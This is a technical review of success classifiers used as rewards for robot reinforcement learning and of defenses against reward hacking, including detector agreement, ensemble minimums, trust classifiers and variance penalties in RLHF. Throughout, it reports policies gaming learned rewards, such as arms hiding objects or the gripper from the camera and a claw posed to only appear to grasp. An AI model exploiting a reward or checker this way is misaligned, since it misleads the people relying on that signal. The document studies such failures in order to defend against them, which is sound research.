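# Uncertainty-aware and regularized success classifiers as defenses against reward exploitation

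## How a success classifier becomes a reward, and why it errs on unfamiliar states

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward. Supplying the reward is often the hardest part of training a robot that works from camera images. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes how roboticists have used thermal cameras to track liquids and accelerometers to tell whether a door was open. A success classifier replaces this extra equipment. It is a neural network that takes an observation or a video and outputs the probability that the task has been accomplished. That probability, or a value computed from it, serves as the reward.

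But the classifier makes mistakes, and the policy learns from them too. A false positive is a state that the classifier scores as a success although the task is not done. A policy exploits the classifier when it earns reward by reaching false positives instead of doing the task, which is also called reward hacking. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the classifier or how they interpret its score. Some require an ensemble of separately trained classifiers to agree, some calibrate the classifier so that its confidence matches how often it is right, and some smooth its output.

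### From success examples to a reward

Training a success classifier starts with success examples, which are observations of the finished task, such as a mug on its coaster or a book in its slot. Singh and colleagues gave their robot 80 examples for each of three real tasks. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) used 500 for a simulated four-legged walker and 10,000 for a simulated arm that pushed a cylinder. The classifier also needs examples of failure. The simplest source is a policy that acts at random, since it will almost never finish the task.

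Training then adjusts the network to give high probabilities to the successes and low ones to the failures. The usual loss is −log p for each success and −log(1 − p) for each failure, where p is the predicted probability of success. The network's raw output, called the logit, can be any number. Its last step converts the logit to a probability using p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 2 means about 88%. The trained classifier then scores each state the policy reaches, and the learning algorithm changes the policy to raise the expected total score. Nobody checks the scores during this process, which makes the method attractive because a training run can pass through hundreds of thousands of states.

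Four versions of the reward are in use: the probability p, its logarithm, its logit, and a 0 or 1 that depends on whether p clears a threshold. They rank states in the same order (though the threshold creates many ties), but the reward values they assign differ greatly.

| Logit as reward | p as reward | log p as reward | 1 if p exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | −5.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
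| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.9999997 | −0.0000003 | 1 |

A policy usually begins at very low logits, where p is almost flat and barely distinguishes failures that are closer to success from those further away. Log p and the logit still have a slope there. Singh and colleagues chose log p partly because it often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, and such gradually rising reward, called reward shaping, guides a learner before its first success. At high logits, p and log p level off while the logit keeps climbing, so a policy rewarded with the logit always gains by finding a state with a still higher score. A thresholded reward gives nothing extra for extreme scores, but it also gives the learner no guidance.

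### Why rare errors are enough

A classifier that misjudges one state in ten thousand is excellent for sorting a fixed set of videos but may be useless as a reward, because training does not sample states at random. Training moves the policy toward the states that score highest, so if the policy can reach a misjudged state that scores above a real success, it ends up there. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways to check robot behavior, makes the same distinction. Errors average out when engineers use a score to choose among behaviors produced without it, but one rare region of wrong scores can spoil a score that they train on.

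Engineers often penalize a policy for straying from its starting behavior, with a weight β on the penalty. The best policy under that penalty has an exact solution: it produces each behavior τ with probability proportional to π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β), where π₀ is the starting policy and r the score. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to predict what robot policies will learn. In an invented example, the starting policy succeeds 1% of the time, with a score of 0.9, and produces a false positive 0.1% of the time, with a score of 0.99. Everything else scores 0.1. At β = 0.1, false positives grow from 0.1% of behavior to about 19%, while real successes reach 78%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.03, false positives make up two thirds. Even if they scored only 0.9, the same as successes, they would grow to about 9% at β = 0.1, because they would still score far above the ordinary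 failures that make up most of the starting policy's behavior.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general proof that a learned reward can have low error on its data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one. This happens mainly because optimization shifts the policy toward situations that the data barely covered. A small enough average error does guarantee a good policy, but for any error level fixed in advance, there are realistic data distributions for which it is not small enough. Similar problems persist when the policy is penalized for straying from a reference policy.

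Xu and Denil (2019) give examples of this in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, where they trained simulated robot arms with a reward model fitted to a fixed set of labeled images. The labels were graded rewards rather than success or failure, but the mechanism is the same. In a lifting task, the arm dropped the object and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high. In a stacking task, the arm learned to hide all the objects from the camera.

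### Why scores run high far from the data

An unfamiliar state is one unlike those the classifier was trained on. A standard network fails to give such states the score near 50% that one might hope for, and a one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose each state is a number x, all successes are at x = 1, all failures are at x = −1, and training has produced the logit 3x. The classifier then scores real successes at 95% and real failures at 5%, so it classifies its training data well.

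If the policy reaches x = 5, far from any training example, the logit is 15 and the score is above 99.99%, higher than that of any real success. With the logit as the reward, the policy gets 15 for this state and 3 for doing the task. With a reward of 1 for scores above 50% and 0 otherwise, it gets 1 for either. Raising the threshold to 99% makes things worse, because real successes then get 0 while x = 5 still gets 1.

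The training loss does not discourage this, because it sums errors only at x = 1 and x = −1 and so does not penalize any score at x = 5. A steeper line also lowers the loss. Changing the logit from 3x to 6x reduces the loss on each example from 0.049 to 0.002 and makes the line rise twice as fast beyond the data.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that deep networks have the same problem. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, inside each. Because the regions are finite in number and have flat sides, an input moved straight outward from the origin eventually enters one region and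 never leaves it. From then on, every class's output changes linearly with distance, so the gap between the leading class and the rest grows without limit, and the leading class's probability tends to 100%.

The theorem requires the network to be piecewise linear throughout, which covers convolutional and residual layers, leaky ReLU, and average and max pooling. No region may give two classes exactly the same slopes; for a success classifier with a single logit, this means the logit must not be flat in any region. The result holds for almost every direction, and only if the inputs are unbounded. Camera images don't meet this last condition, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this but add that the same technique can still produce high-confidence predictions on images. The theorem also guarantees high confidence only in some class, which may well be failure.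 It explains why a high score on a strange image is unsurprising, but it does not prove that a given classifier has reachable false positives.

It does rule out some easy repairs. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate confidence, divides the logit by a constant. Dividing by 3 in the example above still leaves x = 5 with a score of 99.3%, while the real success at x = 1 drops to 73%, so their order does not change. Letting the classifier abstain when its confidence is low does not help either, because its confidence is high on these unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues also show that the problem comes from the architecture: radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored examples, return to near-equal probabilities far from the data. For ordinary image networks, they proposed training the network to give near-equal probabilities on noise images. This lowered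 confidence on noise and on unrelated image collections with little loss of accuracy, though no policy was searching for inputs that still received high confidence.

### Frozen and retrained classifiers

The classifier described so far is frozen, which means engineers train it once and do not update it while the policy learns. They can instead use a retrained classifier, which they keep updating during learning by adding the states the policy visits as examples of failure.

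The standard method of this kind is variational inverse control with events (VICE), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018. It needs only success examples at the start. The algorithm runs the current policy and collects the states it visits, trains the classifier to distinguish the success examples from those states, updates the policy on the new reward, and repeats. If the policy drifts to x = 5, that state enters the training set as a failure and its score falls. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them. Fu and colleagues give the classifier the form D = e^f/(e^f + π), where f is the learned log-probability of success and π is the policy's probability of taking the chosen action. Its logit is f − log π, so the reward is the estimated log-probability of success plus a bonus for keeping actions varied.

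Fu and colleagues compared VICE with two alternatives: a frozen classifier trained with negative examples from a random policy, and a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside it. The figures are final distances to the goal, averaged over five trials, for the variant that gives a reward at every time step. Lower is better.

| Task | Frozen classifier | VICE | True 0 or 1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
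| Maze, from images | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged walker | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder, from images | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

On the two harder tasks, VICE did better than training on the true 0 or 1 reward because of the shaping effect. The true reward is accurate but gives no guidance until the first success. The walker started 3 metres from its goal, so the policy trained on the frozen classifier had made almost no progress. In another variant, which requires success only once per episode, it ended an average of 3.93 metres away, farther than it started.

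Singh and colleagues found the same on a real robot arm. A frozen classifier gave a success rate of 0% on all three of their tasks: pushing a mug, draping a cloth and shelving a book. Exploitation may not explain all of these failures, although the papers lean towards that explanation, because a success rate cannot distinguish a policy that found false positives from one that never found anything to learn from. In Singh and colleagues' simulated door-opening task, the true 0 or 1 reward failed about as badly as the frozen classifier, even though it has no false positives to exploit. VICE without further help also scored 0% on the real mug task, compared with 100% on the cloth and 60% on the book.

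Retraining the classifier creates the opposite problem. VICE labels every visited state a failure, including states on the way to success and, later on, successes themselves. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the early stage with a small maze in which the policy starts in one corner and the success examples lie in the opposite one. The classifier can separate the two groups with a sharp boundary anywhere in between, and can give every state the policy has reached a probability arbitrarily close to zero. A policy rewarded with p then gets almost no reward in any of those states, so the reward doesn't show it which way to go. Common remedies such as weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, gave the reward a slope in this maze, but the slope led to the wrong place. *MURAL* instead uses normalized maximum likelihood, a technique that scores unfamiliar states as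 undecided between success and failure.

Xu and Denil looked at the later stage, when the policy has become competent, using a close relative of VICE that learns from whole demonstrations. As learning progressed on the lifting task, the classifier still recognized the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted a shrinking share of new ones as successes, because it relied on incidental features of the training set. They also found that a reward model trained on fixed labels greatly overestimated the reward, while the same model combined with a classifier that treated the policy's states as negatives greatly underestimated it. The resulting policies were about equally poor.

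Xu and Denil's own remedy was to treat the policy's states as unlabeled and assume that a fraction η of them were successes. Reward errors were smallest and the lifting policy performed best with η at 0.5. In the version that learns from demonstrations, the classifier labeled everything a failure when η was low and everything a success when it was high. They chose η by search and held it constant, although the true fraction rises as the policy improves.

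People still use both kinds. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training real robots, lets the user choose between a fixed classifier and VICE.

### Two sources of false positives

The states in which the objects are hidden or the gripper has vanished are unfamiliar. The classifier had no training data for them, so its scores there are arbitrary extrapolations. A good measure of uncertainty should help, because it can detect that these images are unlike anything in the training set.

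Other false positives occur in states that look ordinary. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues asked a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and scored it with Robometer, a large reward model for robots. A success test with a probability threshold of 0.6 fired on 73% of the real successes and on 89% of the runs in which the robot had opened a different drawer. Those runs looked like successes because they showed a robot hand on an open drawer. The model's error was about which drawer the instruction meant, and nothing in the scene was unusual enough to make its prediction uncertain. Several classifiers trained on similar data may well make the same error, so a defense that relies on detecting unfamiliar states or disagreement between classifiers can miss it.

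Remedies for unfamiliar states may therefore not work for familiar states that the classifier mislabels. An experiment that tests only hidden objects and odd poses would miss cases such as the wrong drawer being open.

A defense should be judged by whether it lowers the scores of states where the task is not done and by how it affects the speed of learning. It is easy to do well on either one alone. A classifier that outputs zero everywhere has no false positives but gives the policy nothing to learn from, while one that scores states too generously may quickly lead the policy to the wrong place. Singh and colleagues point out that only false positives lead to exploitation, since a policy trained to maximize its score avoids states that score low. False negatives slow learning by withholding reward from a policy that is on the right track.

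Checking for false scores requires an independent record, from the simulator or a human observer, of what happened in the states the trained policy visits. Wan and colleagues describe this kind of measurement as largely undeveloped in robotics. Accuracy and calibration measured on a test set collected beforehand are not enough, because training changes which states the classifier has to judge. Many experiments report only the final success rate, which rises both when a defense removes false positives and when it only makes the reward easier to learn from.

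## Requiring several detectors to agree: plug insertion and simulated manipulation

One defense against a classifier's false positives is to train a second classifier and give the reward only when both report success. The policy can then earn a false reward only in a state that both misjudge. *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position* (Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues, 2018) reported that this stopped a real robot from exploiting its success detector. A year later, Xu and Denil found that a similar rule showed early promise in simulation but then failed.

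### Two detectors for a plug

Vecerik and colleagues gave a robot arm two tasks, pushing a round peg into a hole with 0.5 mm of clearance and pressing a flexible two-pronged clip into a housing. A motorized mount moved the socket by 2 to 4 centimetres between attempts. Because the clip bends, the robot's joint angles don't show whether it is inserted, so the reward had to come from a camera in the robot's hand.

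Their detector is a small network that reduces each image to eight numbers, called features, and computes the probability of insertion from them. They trained it on images recorded while a person steered the robot for a few minutes, then froze it. Freezing saved a lot of computation, because the learning algorithm reuses stored steps roughly 10,000 times for each new step the robot takes, and a frozen network has to process each image only once. The policy received the eight features as input, along with the arm's positions, velocities and torques. It could not solve the tasks with a moving socket without the features.

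They took two precautions against false positives. The first was to train with soft labels, 0.999 for inserted and 0.001 for not inserted, instead of 1 and 0. For a label t, the loss −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p) is lowest at p = t, so confidence above 99.9%, which corresponds to a logit of about 6.9, increases the loss. (Vecerik and colleagues give the logit as 3.8, but that corresponds to about 98%.) In the earlier one-dimensional example, with successes at x = 1 and failures at x = −1, soft labels would stop the line from steepening beyond 6.9x. But they limit confidence only on the training images, so the unfamiliar state at x = 5 would still get a logit of about 34.5.

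The second precaution was to give a reward of 1 only when the probability exceeded 88% (a logit of 2), and 0 otherwise. Policies still occasionally found false positives, which Vecerik and colleagues assumed were caused by the shared features. The detector's output depends only on those eight numbers and the policy receives all of them, so the policy can learn which combinations produce a reward, whether or not the plug is inserted.

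They therefore trained a second detector and kept its features from the policy. The robot received a reward only when both detectors exceeded 88%. They report that this prevented the exploitation and further reduced false positives, but do not give the number of false positives before or after.

After 6,000 steps, or about 20 minutes of interaction, the robot succeeded in 97% of peg insertions and 77% of clip insertions, averaged over four and six runs respectively. With 30,000 steps, the clip figure reached 98%. Vecerik and colleagues ran ablations that removed the visual features, the deliberate failures among the demonstrations, several terms of the training loss and the pretraining, but none that removed the second detector. They also added that detector and hid its features at the same time, so either change could have caused the improvement. Separating the two effects would take one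 run with two visible detectors and another with a single hidden one. They also mention no independent check of the detectors' outputs, so any remaining false positives may have counted as successes.

### Taking the minimum over an ensemble

Requiring two detectors to both exceed 88% is the same as requiring the lower of their scores to exceed 88%. Taking the minimum of several predictions extends this rule to graded rewards. Xu and Denil tested this version, which they credit to Vecerik and colleagues. The members of the ensemble they used were trained on the same data and differed only in their random initial weights. Xu and Denil do not state how many members the ensemble had.

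They used three simulated tasks: making a two-legged walker move forward, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one. They ran every method five times on each task. The reward models learned from 50 trajectories for walking, 50 for lifting and 200 for stacking, all labeled with the true reward. The trajectories came from every stage of an expert policy's training, from random movement to mastery. A roboticist would rarely have data this broad, since collecting it required training a policy on the true reward.

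With a single reward model, the walker soon stopped improving, and it could earn high predicted reward by holding a walking pose without moving. The ensemble did better at first, but then its policy deteriorated too. Xu and Denil attribute this to no member being able to predict reward reliably in the states the policy had reached. That fits the result, though they don't report the members' separate predictions. On the lifting task, the ensemble did about as well as the single model. The arm's camera tricks described earlier came from policies trained on a single model, so they don't directly show how the ensemble's minimum would have scored those states.

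The experiment casts doubt on Vecerik and colleagues' explanation. Xu and Denil's policies received positions and velocities instead of images, and no features from the reward model, yet they still found its errors. A policy can find errors by trying actions and receiving reward, so hiding a detector's features may slow exploitation but can't be relied on to prevent it.

### Why the members must err in different places

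Suppose each state consists of two numbers, x and y. The successes are at x = 1 and the failures at x = −1, and y is 0 in all the training data. Training determines how strongly each detector responds to x but doesn't change its response to y, which is set by the random starting weights. One detector might have the logit 3x + 2y and another 3x − 2y.

Suppose the policy now reaches a failure state with x = −1 and y = 5. The first detector gives it a logit of 7, a success probability of 99.9%, while the second gives it −13, a probability close to zero. Taking the minimum correctly rejects this state. In general, the lower logit is 3x − 2|y|, which falls as the state moves away from the data in either direction along y.

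But if the second detector were 3x + y, its logit for the same failure would be 2, and both scores would reach 88%. Taking the minimum also doesn't help at x = 5 and y = 0, where all these detectors have a logit of 15 because they learned the same slope from the same data. A larger ensemble doesn't guarantee safety either. If the detectors are linear and there are at least as many unfamiliar directions as detectors, there is almost always some direction in which all the logits rise together. Real networks are not linear and a robot cannot reach every state, so an extra detector may still remove most of the false positives the robot can reach.

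Detectors that rely on the same evidence can also make the same errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched a claw hand on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. A second person watching the same screen would probably have been fooled too. Current reward models have similar trouble with blocked views. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 of them on videos of real robots, and none signaled when the view needed to judge the task was missing.

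Detectors with different architectures and training data should share fewer errors. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) asked 13 vision-language models to judge 2,197 recorded robot attempts. On average across pairs of models, both were wrong on 28% of the attempts that at least one got wrong, so most errors were not shared.

Combining the models still helped very little. A majority vote of the best three had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 0.5. On assembly tasks that depend on contact, which are the closest to plug insertion, the vote reached only 0.55. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully seated, so a vote cannot recover a detail that all the models miss. Apart from two models that answered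 "failure" almost regardless of the video, all eleven models were wrong about the same 59 attempts. Requiring unanimity would reject more failures than a majority vote does, but it would still misjudge those 59 attempts, and nobody had trained a policy to look for more of them.

Agreement among detectors can't show whether they share an error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for language-model judges. If every judge overrates a response of quality q by h, the scores are the same as those of judges who correctly rate a response of quality q + h. No calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. This includes taking the minimum score and penalizing disagreement, a method researchers have tested mainly on language models. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a force sensor reading or a person's inspection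 of the plug.

### A classifier for where the reward can be trusted

Xu and Denil's alternative was to keep one reward model and train a second network to judge whether a state lies where that model can be trusted. The method works as follows:

1. Train the reward model r on the labeled states.
2. Let the policy act, and store the states it visits.
3. Train a trust classifier D, using the labeled states as examples of where r is reliable and the policy's states as unlabeled examples.
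4. Give the policy the reward r(s) if D(s) is above 0.5, and zero otherwise.
5. Update the policy and repeat from step 2.

Step 3 is difficult because no one has marked any states as unreliable, and the policy's experience mixes reliable and unreliable ones. The labeled states can be treated as reliable, since r was fitted to them and its training error can confirm that it is accurate there. Positive-unlabeled learning handles the lack of unreliable examples by using the assumed fraction η described earlier, called the class prior. Here, η is the share of the policy's states that are reliable.

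If D calls a state unreliable, the usual loss is −log(1 − D). Its average over the policy's states is η times its average over the reliable ones plus (1 − η) times its average over the unreliable ones. The labeled states can stand in for the reliable ones, so subtracting their share leaves the loss on the unreliable states, without anyone having to identify them. The full loss is:

L = η · mean over labeled states of [−log D] + max(−β, mean over policy states of [−log(1 − D)] − η · mean over labeled states of [−log(1 − D)])

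The second part estimates a loss that cannot be negative, but a flexible network can push the estimate below zero by memorizing the labeled images. If the estimate falls below −β, the training algorithm takes a step that raises it. Xu and Denil set β to zero for walking and lifting.

Suppose η is 0.5 and the network has memorized the data, scoring every labeled state at 0.99 and every state the policy visits at 0.01. The estimate is then 0.01 − 0.5 × 4.61, or about −2.3, and training counteracts the memorization. If half of the policy's states score 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the estimate is about 0.005 and the network can stay as it is. The class prior therefore determines roughly what share of the policy's states the network should accept.

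Treating all the policy's states as negatives removes this protection. As with the retrained classifiers in the previous section, the network starts relying on incidental details once the policy improves. It then marks good states as unreliable, so the policy gets zero reward where r was accurate. With this version, performance on lifting improved at first and then gradually declined. Performance on stacking was similar to that of the positive-unlabeled version for a while, then leveled off and got worse.

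The class prior η also sets how strict the trust classifier is. With unlimited data, minimizing the loss would give D = η · p/u, where p is how often a state occurs in the labeled data and u is how often it occurs in the policy's experience. A reward then passes the classifier when p/u exceeds 1/(2η). At η = 0.25, the state must be more than twice as common in the labeled data as in the policy's experience; at η = 0.5, it only has to be more common. Xu and Denil used 0.7 for stacking and 0.5 for lifting.

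A classifier that treats the policy's states as negatives, with equal weight on both sets, would ideally output p/(p + u). This also exceeds 0.5 when p is larger than u, so with unlimited data the two methods would produce the same boundary at η = 0.5. The practical advantage probably comes from the limit on memorization. The lifting results fit this, since Xu and Denil report similar performance for every method except the one with the max term.

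With that term, the lifting policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward, and the stacking policy also reached the best possible performance. In their examples, the reward dropped to zero as soon as the gripper left the camera's view. The method still worked when they changed the shape of the irrelevant objects on the table, which a memorizing network could easily have used to tell the policy's images from the labeled ones.

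This is better evidence than Vecerik and colleagues offer, because the simulator supplies the true reward and there are several alternatives to compare. However, the comparison with the ensemble is slightly uneven, because the trust classifier kept learning from the states the policy visited while the ensemble was frozen. That extra information was not enough by itself, since the classifier that treated policy states as negatives also had it and did no better on lifting than the single reward model.

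The method can still fail in two ways. If a failure looks like the labeled data, the trust classifier will accept the reward r assigns to it, however wrong. If the policy ends up spending nearly all its time exploiting errors, a class prior fixed at 0.5 will still push the network to accept about half of its inputs.

### What a withheld reward costs

Setting the reward to zero in unfamiliar states is safe only if all rewards are zero or higher, a condition Xu and Denil state. If the reward is log p, every ordinary state scores below zero, so a reward of zero would make unfamiliar states the most rewarding.

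Even a suitable 0 or 1 reward gives no guidance before the first success. Vecerik and colleagues avoided this problem by having a person show the robot 20 to 30 successful insertions and the same number of deliberate failures, such as inserting only one prong of the clip. Imitating demonstrations alone solved about 40% of the clip insertions with a moving socket, so the robot could start collecting rewards early. Without demonstrations, requiring two detectors to agree would have made an already very hard search harder.

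Xu and Denil's policies instead got early guidance from small rewards for the states an untrained policy reaches. The trust classifier let these rewards through because the labeled data included an untrained policy's random movements. If the data had contained only successes, the classifier would probably have rejected most of those states.

Requiring agreement does less harm once successes do occur. If each of two detectors recognizes 95% of real successes, a rule that requires both accepts between 90% and 95%. How much the misses matter depends on whether they persist. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes a test on robots that use a success detector to decide when to start the next command. Randomly corrupting 10% of the verdicts did not reduce performance. At higher rates, false positives reduced it badly and false negatives only moderately. But the errors were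 independent between checks, so a success missed at one check would usually register at the next. A real detector may keep missing the same success while the scene stays the same.

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both sides of this trade-off with a reward for progress through a task. The model compares the robot's last few frames with clips from one successful demonstration, and rewards the policy only when the best match is further along than before and similar enough to count as confident. Removing the confidence requirement let in unreliable matches, while making it too strict suppressed useful reward, and both changes lowered success on the two tasks used for this test. In one pair of cloth-folding attempts, the failed attempt earned half as much total reward as the successful one when confidence was required, and about 1.89 times as much when it was not. This is a single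 example, and in the simulated experiments the policies also received the true success signal, which reduces the incentive to exploit the learned reward.

Caution has a similar drawback in *SOLE-R1* (2026), which rewards robots using a model that reasons about video. When the model fails to detect a small but important event, it tends to give a low progress score. This reduces reward hacking, but it can also withhold reward for near misses that the policy needs to build on.

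### Several checks in recent robot systems

Two later systems for similar insertion work use a single detector. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a robot whose tasks include inserting computer memory modules. For some tasks, its developers recorded extra examples of false positives and false negatives and trained the classifier on them. This addresses errors people have noticed, but a second detector might also catch others. *PAKT* (2026) covers peg insertion and three other assembly tasks. Each task has one classifier, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier's score exceeds 85%.

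Other developers have given the detector more camera views. In *WoVR+* (2026), a single frozen classifier receives images from a camera on the robot's head and one on each wrist, joined into one picture. *RMTL* (2026) scores each camera's view separately with a vision-language model and combines the scores, which reduced the noise from blocked views. Extra cameras should make it harder to hide an object, provided they are in different places. The simulated arm in Xu and Denil's experiments already had two cameras, but both were in front of it.

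*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) comes closer to requiring agreement. A first check discards attempts that differ greatly from expert behavior, and a vision-language model then judges whether the rest succeeded. The main purpose is to reduce calls to the model, but the two checks also catch different errors. The first can reject strange movements, and the second can distinguish attempts that look almost the same except for the object's final position.

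Some systems combine judgments that are far less independent. *TOPReward* (2026) asks one vision-language model several differently worded questions and combines the answers. This worked well on 279 recorded attempts, but all the answers come from the same network and the same images. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) used three vision-language models to evaluate robot policies and kept the two that agreed most. Choosing models this way makes the ratings more consistent, but it could be the wrong choice for a reward, since two models may agree because they make the same mistakes.

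Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), uses one detector to check whether the policy's successive actions are consistent and another to ask a vision-language model about the video. It reports a failure if either detector does, so an attempt passes only if both accept it. The consistency check alone caught 12% of the failures in which the robot stopped making progress. Together, the detectors caught 96% of all failures, with a false-alarm rate of 14%. Sentinel monitors robots at work and does not reward them, so these figures come from policies that were not trained to get past it.

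## Subtracting a penalty for disagreement: reward-model ensembles in language models

If an ensemble's lowest score becomes the reward, one member's mistake can deny reward to a real success. A disagreement penalty is a milder rule that takes the average score and subtracts an amount that grows with the spread among the members' scores. The most controlled tests of such penalties come from language models, with reward models trained on human preferences between texts instead of success detectors. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. It estimates the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model is the policy and the score is its reward.

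The rules for combining scores and the arithmetic of shared and separate errors carry over to success classifiers, because neither depends on what the scores describe. Preferences, however, determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so two equally good reward models can differ by a constant, which makes the minimum and spread of their scores meaningless. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Success classifiers don't need this step, since their labels apply to single states. A language model also starts out writing passable answers, whereas a robot may have to search for its first success, so an overly strict reward probably hinders a robot more.

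### Mean, minimum and penalized mean

Suppose five success classifiers score the same state at 0.95, 0.90, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.20. Their mean is 0.79 and their minimum is 0.20. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.087. (Dividing by four instead of five, as statisticians often do for small samples, gives 0.109.) The usual disagreement penalty gives the reward

mean − λ · variance,

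where λ sets how strict the rule is. With λ = 1 the reward is 0.70, and with λ = 5 it is 0.35. Some researchers subtract the standard deviation instead, which is the square root of the variance. That gives 0.49 here.

If all five classifiers score a state at 0.95, the variance is zero and all of these rules return 0.95, even if the task is not done. Disagreement penalties can therefore lower a false positive's score only when the classifiers disagree about it.

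The size of the penalty also depends on whether disagreement is measured in logits or probabilities. If two classifiers give logits of 5 and 15, their probabilities differ by only 0.007. A penalty computed from probabilities therefore almost disappears at the extreme scores that classifiers can give far from their training data. Computing the penalty from logits preserves the difference, but it also penalizes states that both classifiers correctly and confidently call successes.

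### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all special cases or approximations of one expression:

effective reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the ensemble's members. To derive it, they imagine an adversary who may give some members more weight than others in order to lower the average score. The adversary pays β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new weights are from equal ones. The effective reward is the lowest total of average score and payment that the adversary can reach, and the adversary reaches it by weighting each member in proportion to e^(−r/β).

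In the example with β = 0.1, 99.7% of the weight goes to the classifier that gave 0.20, so the weighted average is 0.202. Adding the reweighting penalty of 0.159 gives an effective reward of about 0.36. The effective reward approaches the minimum as β shrinks and the mean as β grows, because a larger β penalizes reweighting more.

If the members' scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces exactly to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) is the right rule in that case. The five scores are far from normally distributed, and the approximation becomes inaccurate when β is small.

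| β | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | −3.56 |

In the last two rows, the variance penalty pushes the reward below the lowest score that any classifier gave. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution can't be estimated from a few members. Even the variance estimate is imprecise, with a typical error of about 71% of the true value when there are five members.

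They also set β equal to the weight on the penalty for straying from the starting policy, though they note that the two could differ. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the starting probability of each behavior by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). With β = 0.1 and an ordinary failure that scores 0.1, the disputed state gains a factor of about 970 over the ordinary failure if the reward is the mean, and 14 if it is the effective reward. A failure that all five classifiers score at 0.95 gains a factor of about 4,900 under either rule.

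The paper is purely theoretical, and its mathematics does not establish whether to be pessimistic at all. Treating the uncertain reward as an ordinary probability problem, with no adversary, gives the same formula with both minus signs removed. The disputed state then gets 0.92, more than the mean, so disagreement raises the reward.

### How much ensembles helped in 2023

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) introduced these three rules for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used ensembles of three to ten reward models and simulated human preferences with synthetic labels. This let them observe over-optimization, where the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. They found that ensembles reduced over-optimization, particularly with the minimum or the variance penalty.

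Eisenstein and colleagues tested the idea on human labels and reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they fine-tuned every copy five times with different random seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They used these to compare five-member ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining with ensembles whose members didn't.

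The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary tests. On a Reddit summarization task, the largest ones predicted the preferred summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when used to choose outputs. When two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining were more likely to overrate each other's top-rated responses. Success classifiers built on the same pretrained image network may well have the same weakness, even if their final layers are trained separately.

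The first test used best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. A larger reward model then judged whether the pick was better than a response from the starting policy. On the summarization task, responses picked by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons. Averaging the scores of five models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%. Averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%, about a third fewer losses than with the single model.

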